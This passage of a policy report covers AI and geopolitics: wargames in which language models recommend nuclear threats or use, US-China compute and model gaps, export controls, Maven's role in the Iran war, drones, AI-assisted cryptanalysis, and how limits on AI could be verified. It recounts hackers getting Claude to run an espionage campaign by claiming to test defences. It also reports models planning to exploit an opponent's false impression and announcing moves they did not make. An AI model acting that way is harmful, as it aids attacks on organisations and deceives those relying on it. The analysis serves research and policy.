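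This experiment was small, with only a few runs of each version. The models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the experiment differed from Payne's in two ways. League and Dawson admit they do not know which change mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the two features separately.

Some of Payne's evidence supports their suspicion. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they had to act before an opportunity passed, and takes this as support for theories of preventive war. But one of Claude's explanations reads "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the model was partly repeating its instructions. Payne also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, then found the models discussing how useful it was to seem unpredictable.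 The scoring may have mattered too, since a player could win outright with a nuclear strike, an outcome real leaders have little reason to expect.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, dropped the contest and asked eight models what a country should do in 151 short scenarios. By varying the country and the wording, and asking every question five times, they collected about 380,000 answers. In crises where escalation was possible, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

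Part of the gap between these rates and Payne's much higher one comes from how the studies count nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players chose on every turn, so each game gave about 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the probability were 2 per cent each time, and each choice were independent, nuclear weapons would be used in 48 per cent of games. Reaching Payne's figure would take a probability of about 9 per cent. The models in Payne's contests therefore seem to have been more likely to use nuclear weapons than those in the benchmark, but by less than the headline rates suggest.

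Jensen and colleagues also found that wording mattered less than which country the models advised. Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. The average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since the models often mentioned a country's official doctrine.

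The rules of a game have a large effect, but they cannot explain everything, because the eight models answered the same questions differently. Each model's answers to the same question also varied. All five agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a model once could get advice that the model would not give if asked again.

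Restraint in a crisis did not predict support for arms control. When asked whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread, GLM answered against cooperation 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent, while ERNIE favoured it 59 per cent of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it opposed cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. Each question included an official's opinion, which may have influenced the answers.

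### Patterns across the games

People and models tended to act more forcefully when they thought time was short. American players who expected a lasting advantage from AGI wanted to act sooner than normal procedures allowed, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive as a deadline approached. Falling behind had a similar effect. Governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes attacked whoever was ahead, and the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's games began when models faced defeat or a threat to their survival.

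Another common problem was not knowing what an opponent had done or meant. RAND's players could not choose a policy towards China until they knew who had attacked them. In Payne's games, only the player affected by an accident knew it was accidental, and models sometimes planned to exploit the false impression it gave. A hotline would let a leader explain an accident, but the opponent would have to believe the explanation. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time, and the other two models' actions matched theirs about three-quarters of the time, so opponents had good reason to doubt them.

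These similarities would be stronger evidence if the games were independent. The models learned from the same strategic writing that the games' designers and many of RAND's players have studied. A shared assumption, such as the belief that a state must act before its position weakens, could therefore produce the same result in every game.

Cooperation appeared mainly when players faced a common danger or were not told to win. RAND's players wanted to work with China against a rogue AI, and League and Dawson's models found ways to resolve their border dispute until one side received a goal that would disadvantage the other.

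## Observed effects so far on national capacity, war and cyber operations

Researchers have to estimate which country is ahead in AI from customs records, company accounts and test scores, and the answer depends heavily on what they measure. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by only a few months.

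### Chips, money and electricity

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Such estimates usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the performance.

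Private American investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is 23 times the Chinese figure, according to The Next Web (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the index counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
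| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Largest chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | about $12 billion |
| Notable models | 50 | 30 |
| Best score on Epoch's index, 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 |

China publishes little about its computing infrastructure, so estimates of its compute are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using data up to July 2025, treated its figures for Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Figures for private investment leave out Chinese state support. China leads on some other measures, including robots and top research papers, of which it has a 41 per cent share.

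The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and Stanford HAI finds that they use more energy than those in any other region. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it is short of chips rather than power.

The United States and China both depend on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. That gives Beijing an economic reason to avoid a war over the island, though that reason will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

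Between 2013 and 2024, European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts, compared with $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI.

### How many months behind?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing the gap between two models' scores by 14 gives a rough lag in years.

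The best Chinese score in Epoch's data of 1 September is 157.3, achieved by Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, the 5.2-point gap equals 0.37 years, or a little over four months. Comparing dates gives a similar estimate, because the first American model to pass Kimi's score, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, did so on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi's release.

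By December the two methods disagreed. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

| | Mid-July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best American score | 162.5 | 174 |
| Kimi K3's score | 157.3 | 157.3 |
| Gap in points | 5.2 | 16.7 |
| Lag at 14 points a year | 4.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Time since an American model first passed Kimi K3's score | 4.4 months | 9 months |

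The methods give different estimates because American models improved faster than the trend. These models gained about 15 points between early March and early November, a pace of nearly 23 points a year. Nine months is the better estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and it matches the upper figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Nine months would be too high if a Chinese company has released a better model since September.

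All these figures are approximate. The 90 per cent range around Kimi K3's score is five points wide, equivalent to about four months of progress. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive, and the score of one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed by nearly two points between two versions of the data. Epoch AI also says that developers seem to tune open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more aggressively to the benchmarks. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the real gap may be larger.

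Other tests give similar results. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. When Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) about Kimi K3 in July, the lag had fallen to the bottom of its usual range but had not disappeared. The lag also varied by field. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found the model significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest leading models.

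Stanford's index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The much-quoted 2.7 per cent figure compares ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March the top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. The percentage difference between these ratings means little, because the scale, like the one for chess players, has no true zero. On such a scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56 per cent of the votes. Votes on ordinary chats are also a poor guide to which model could find a flaw in a bank's software.

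### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in power

A state's gain from AI depends on how many copies of a model it can run as well as on what each copy can do, which is what benchmarks measure. With seven times China's compute, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. China's disadvantage is smaller in using models than in training them, because generating answers depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip may match Nvidia's on that measure per dollar spent.

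Governments also want different things from AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use rather than reach AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If they succeed, China could gain more from a nine-month-old model than a rival gains from a newer one that its factories and ministries barely use. This is another form of the diffusion argument, which cannot be settled by an index of test scores.

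The same lag in months can also reflect a larger gap in capability at one time than at another. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete. If that still holds, July's gap corresponded to tasks about twice as long and December's to tasks about ten times as long, although the lag in months had only doubled.

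### What export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is even scarcer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

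The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to see. In May 2023 the best Chinese models trailed by between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to The Next Web, and most of that gap closed while the controls were in force. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says that Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". Critics of the controls can also point to Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

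Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies can get around the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI says is generally legal.

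Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese companies would have done even better without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the timing gives this claim some support. For several years Chinese companies could use chips and memory they had bought or smuggled earlier, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. The gap between American and Chinese models widened in the same year. Ahmed attributes the pressure on Chinese laboratories partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. Faster progress in the United States would also have widened the gap, and five months is too short to separate these causes.

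Washington meanwhile relaxed the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far better chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated computing speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year, and more than all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. The three million figure is hypothetical, but it shows that a US policy decision could shift the balance more than years of smuggling.

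The same article claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's total production in 2026. Huawei has little prospect of achieving even a 26-fold increase by 2027.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system built by Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff assign weapons to them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

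Maven speeds up military targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), studied an American army corps that used it in exercises. She found that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

There is much less evidence that Maven changed the outcome. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025, so the attackers would probably have controlled the sky without Maven. Destroying targets faster does not by itself win a war, and the pace of the bombing did not end the danger quickly. Six weeks after the war began, Epoch AI was considering how a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, would affect the construction of data centres.

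One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence against its software. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

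The competing explanations can all be true. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, people made the original error. But a fast system would pass it on, and an officer with many other targets to approve would have little time to notice it. Speed matters even if AI adds no mistakes, because a force that strikes ten times as many targets at the same error rate will make ten times as many errors. Records of who proposed the target and how long anyone looked at it would help settle the dispute, but probably only the Pentagon and its contractors have them.

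The strike also shows a weakness in promises of human control. If Amodei is right, a person approved the attack on the school, so a rule requiring only human approval would not have prevented it.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine more than any other new weapon. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (2025) estimated that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. But human pilots steered most of these drones by video feed, so the effect of drones is not the same as the effect of AI.

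AI helps most in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone then steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 130 drones instead of 670 to score 100 hits.

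If most drones worked that well, AI would multiply the strength of whichever side had it. But when Bondar wrote, only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones carried such software, and both armies had found a cruder way to avoid jamming, using drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable. Each side copied the other's improvements within months. Russia suffered heavy losses in 2024 and took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory. Drones helped to hold the front line, which fits Fearon's guess that cheap firepower favours defenders, but AI made only a modest contribution.

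One operation bore more directly on fears about nuclear stability. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, including one in Siberia, and attacked bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine's security service said that AI could keep a drone on its route if it lost its signal, but smuggling the drones into position mattered more than their software. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the attack had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia kept its submarines and land-based missiles and did not respond with nuclear weapons. The raid shows that cheap weapons can reach one part of a nuclear arsenal, but this falls far short of disarming a state with several kinds of nuclear force.

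### Cyber operations and codes

In the clearest public case of AI in state espionage, the main gain was also speed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude that it was testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, faster than any human team could, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, but it could not have stopped them if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines instead of relying on an American company's servers.

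AI has begun to find cryptographic weaknesses that experts had missed. HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

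Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and every extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery gave no state any secrets and saved many from adopting a weak standard. A government that had made the discovery first and kept it secret could have waited for its rivals to adopt HAWK and then forged their signatures.

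AI has also made known attacks easier to carry out. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that engineers using AI coding agents twice broke the record for factoring the large numbers behind RSA, a widely used form of encryption, in September 2026. The record rose from 829 bits to 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Most current systems use 2,048 bits or more, so the danger is mainly to old equipment and old messages.

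In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

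This is the closest thing so far to a sudden, one-sided advantage, because a state that alone knew of a serious weakness could secretly read its rivals' messages. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so other governments cannot tell which purpose the secrecy serves. The public does not know how serious the weaknesses are. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Britain's experience with public-key cryptography supports this view, since outsiders reinvented it within a few years.

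### Who decides which countries may use a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) relays a report by WIRED that the episode began with American officials' concern about the alleged ties to China of SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had access to the other model, Mythos, through an Anthropic programme. If the report is right, the US government cut off every customer because it was worried about one firm in an allied country.

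Epoch's index gives a rough idea of what those customers lost. The table lists some alternatives from mid-June and converts each gap in score into months, using the trend of 14 points a year.

| Alternative | Developer's country | Score | Behind Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 161.7 | less than 1 month |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 153.6 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | China | 152.0 | 9 months |
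| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 142.5 | 17 months |

The loss was small for general work, because OpenAI sold something almost as good, but it was probably larger for cybersecurity teams that relied on Mythos. OpenAI is also American, however, and at the government's request it initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's June executive order describes the government's early access to new models as voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. If Washington cut off all American models, an ally would have to choose between Chinese models and European ones nearly a year and a half behind.

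After this episode, Washington has a nonproliferation tool that works within hours, needs no treaty and could keep a dangerous model away from an enemy. Each use also gives allies a reason to find suppliers that Washington does not control. In July, two weeks after Anthropic restored its models, Moonshot announced that it would let companies and governments download Kimi K3 and run it on their own systems. Washington cannot withdraw a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. But the largest open models are too big for most organisations to run themselves, and they need chips that are mostly designed by American companies.

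## Technical studies of whether limits on AI can be verified

The chips that train and run AI models are easier to track than the models, because chips are expensive physical objects made in a few factories. Most proposals for verifying an agreement on AI therefore begin with chips. An agreement could limit any of five things, and each would need a different kind of check.

| What the agreement limits | How others could check it | What might escape the check |
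| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Count them, register them and follow them from the factory | Chips sold before the register began |
| Training runs | Examine records of the chips' work | Runs spread over many small sites |
| Capabilities | Test the finished models | Models that nobody declares |
| Research | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Ideas that only a few people know |
| Uses | Watch the data centres where models run | Copies running somewhere else |

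Chips are easier to count than training runs, capabilities or discoveries, but they are harmless in themselves. Governments are more afraid of capabilities and discoveries, which leave little for an inspector to see. Most technical studies therefore use chips and training runs as rough measures of danger.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assessed the main verification methods for the hardest case, in which a rich and capable state tries to cheat. They judged that states could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if governments wanted the agreements enough to admit inspectors. Most of the methods still needed years of development, but they found that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

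### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so a state could replace one conspicuous building with dozens of ordinary ones. The state would still need the chips, which inspectors can track from the factory.

In the simplest method, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start this immediately. But inspectors see only the sites they know about, as in Iraq before 1991, and the host has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

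An international register could record where each chip is and who owns it. New chips would be fairly easy to include because so few factories make them. Older chips would be harder to include, because estimates of how many have been smuggled into China vary so widely that a register would start out missing a large but unknown number of them.

A server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply could only make the chip seem farther away. This method would reveal only the chip's general location and would not require an inspector to enter the building. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could leave it on a computer near the server and move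 the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this method could work.

### Showing what the chips have done

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what it does. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at a precision common in training, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours.

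With compute accounting, a data centre's operator records every job to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose the centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and inspectors can confirm 6.9 million of them. The unconfirmed 300,000 are too few for a run of 10²⁴ operations. But if the same gap appeared every month, the site could complete such a run in under three months, so inspectors would have to account for almost all chip-hours every month.

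Inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the jobs. If the owner has disguised an illegal run as 200 ordinary jobs and inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all jobs, chosen at random, they have an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false entries. But the jobs may contain trade or military secrets, so the inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Monitoring power use and other outward signs would reveal fewer secrets, but a determined state could probably disguise those signs.

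They found it more promising to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out only text. If each group of 128 chips were limited to one megabyte a second, it could still send a great deal of text. But an update for a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 200 gigabytes, so sending one would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands. Engineers could probably build such limits with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Better training methods could weaken the limits, however. If developers compressed the updates a hundredfold, sending each one would take about half an hour, and they might also find ways to send fewer.

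### Testing models and questioning people

Verifying a limit on capabilities requires testing the models themselves. Inspectors have to know they are testing the same model the developer uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets to the other. Nvidia's chips already offer a protected mode that could help, since it can restrict a chip to code both sides have approved while hiding each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a hostile state. They also warned that the science of testing models was young, so even a perfectly secure test might miss a dangerous ability.

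To verify limits on how a state uses a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy. A developer could keep the model inside one well-guarded data centre, where inspectors could watch it. This can't work for models that anyone can download.

Interviews and whistleblowers can help check almost any promise, including limits on research that leaves no trace in a chip. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, and governments could use them now. But they depend on somebody being willing and able to talk, which may take a long time. Ken Alibek described the Soviet biological weapons programme after moving to the United States in 1992, twenty years after Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons.

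AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. A system that both sides trusted could examine a secret model and report only whether it met the rules, which would make it much easier to reassure a rival without exposing secrets. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse work that would break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

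### Rules built into the hardware

Inspectors could rely on a device attached to each chip instead of visiting a data centre. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how states could use such devices, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A secure processor beside the AI chip can prove what the chip has done or restrict what it will do. The processor might compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared, or stop the chip from connecting to too many others. A protective casing could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

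Both sides would have to trust the device. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a government might fear a similar back door in a security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors gave different results. The device could also have two casings, one inside the other.

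Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. The more compromised devices a saboteur needs, the more likely this testing is to catch the sabotage.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would be a good defence against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but nearly useless against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie therefore want several layers of protection, including cameras, background checks on staff and national intelligence agencies that look for cheating.

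### Guarantees about the balance of power

Such devices might ease the commitment problem, because a rising state could accept restrictions that it could not quietly remove later. Two rivals could share access to the most advanced model, with the devices letting it run only on agreed terms, so that neither could gain a monopoly by finishing first. The rivals could also have a mutual veto, under which the chips would accept a new rule, or permission to train a larger model, only if both governments had approved it.

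Aarne and Petrie consider several versions of this idea. Each change might need approval from everyone in a group, or only from a large majority. Approved rules could expire after a time, with a basic set of rules to fall back on.

If the chips became almost unrestricted whenever the two sides failed to agree, a state that wanted to race could just refuse every proposal. If they stopped working instead, a state with few chips could cripple its rival's economy by refusing to agree, with little harm to itself. A tolerable fallback would have to keep ordinary services running while still blocking larger training runs.

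Even a shared model would not make the parties equal, because the United States has the compute to run many more copies of it than China. A guarantee of equality would have to cover compute as well as model access, and the leading state would have to give up much more.

A government could also make or buy new chips without the devices. The guarantee would then last only until the government replaced its old chips. That could still be valuable, because building a large new stock of chips takes time and gives rivals some warning, whereas a government can break an ordinary promise at any moment.

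### What exists and what is only designed

The methods were at very different stages when Scher and Thiergart assessed them in November 2024.

| Stage | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| In use for other purposes, or on sale | On-site counts, cameras, interviews, and protected modes on AI chips |
| Within reach of existing engineering | Limits on data between groups of chips, and one simple kind of flexHEG |
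| Designs that needed much more work | Location checks that resist tampering, data centres that rivals trust, flexHEGs secure enough for a treaty, and AI inspectors |

They expected engineers to need less than two years to design and test the simple flexHEG, which owners could then add to chips they already had. Some of the components are already in commercial products, but Aarne and Petrie warn that companies in a hurry to sell chips often compromise on security. Only the oldest methods, such as cameras and on-site counts, have a track record against states determined to cheat, and that record comes from inspections of nuclear material.

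Martin and Kelly are more confident that outsiders can check limits on AI. In Part II of their article, published by Just Security on 18 November 2026, they name verification, reporting and independent audit as ways to do this. An audit is a stronger check than a report, because an auditor can test the developer's own account against records and what staff say. To verify a treaty between rivals, however, inspectors must also look for undeclared projects. Martin and Kelly's view is therefore most convincing for known companies whose own governments can demand access, and least convincing for a secret state programme.

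### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, has written the full text of a possible agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the advance towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people went on using existing AI. The draft sets these limits:

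- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. In 2025, that many chips cost about $500,000.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing needed to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about a fifth of that needed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be.

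Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, data on power use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored sites until engineers had developed devices secure enough to replace some of the inspectors. Members could impose sanctions on states outside the agreement and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. The treaty would therefore keep the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on, but use it to enforce agreed limits.

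The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the speed assumed earlier. The figures in the other column are based on faster, less precise arithmetic and half of the chips' rated speed, as are the draft's own cost estimates.

| Size of run | At 40% of 16-bit speed | At 50% of 8-bit speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² operations, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
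| 10²⁴ operations, the ban | 5 years | 2 years |

A legal cluster could pass the lower threshold within weeks without anyone noticing, but it would need five years to reach the banned level. The cluster limit therefore protects the ban fairly well as long as people obey it. Secretly linking ten such clusters would cut the time to six months. With 6,600 chips, 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China, it would take less than five days, so even a small gap in the register would leave the treaty open to violation.

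One of the two thresholds can also undermine the other, because a group of 128 chips subject to a data limit could reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months. The data limit would stop much larger runs, but enforcing this treaty would require smaller groups or additional checks.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist. They also list its drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and inspections might expose secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence far above any risk governments tolerate elsewhere.

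### How better algorithms weaken a cap

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

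A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is only about 4 per cent of the central estimate for smuggled chips in China, although a developer also needs computing for experiments and failed attempts. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that new methods introduced in 2026 had made each operation about three times as effective.

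If developers made a threefold gain every year, a treaty with fixed numbers would weaken quickly.

| Years of progress | A run at the 10²⁴ cap would equal one today of | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
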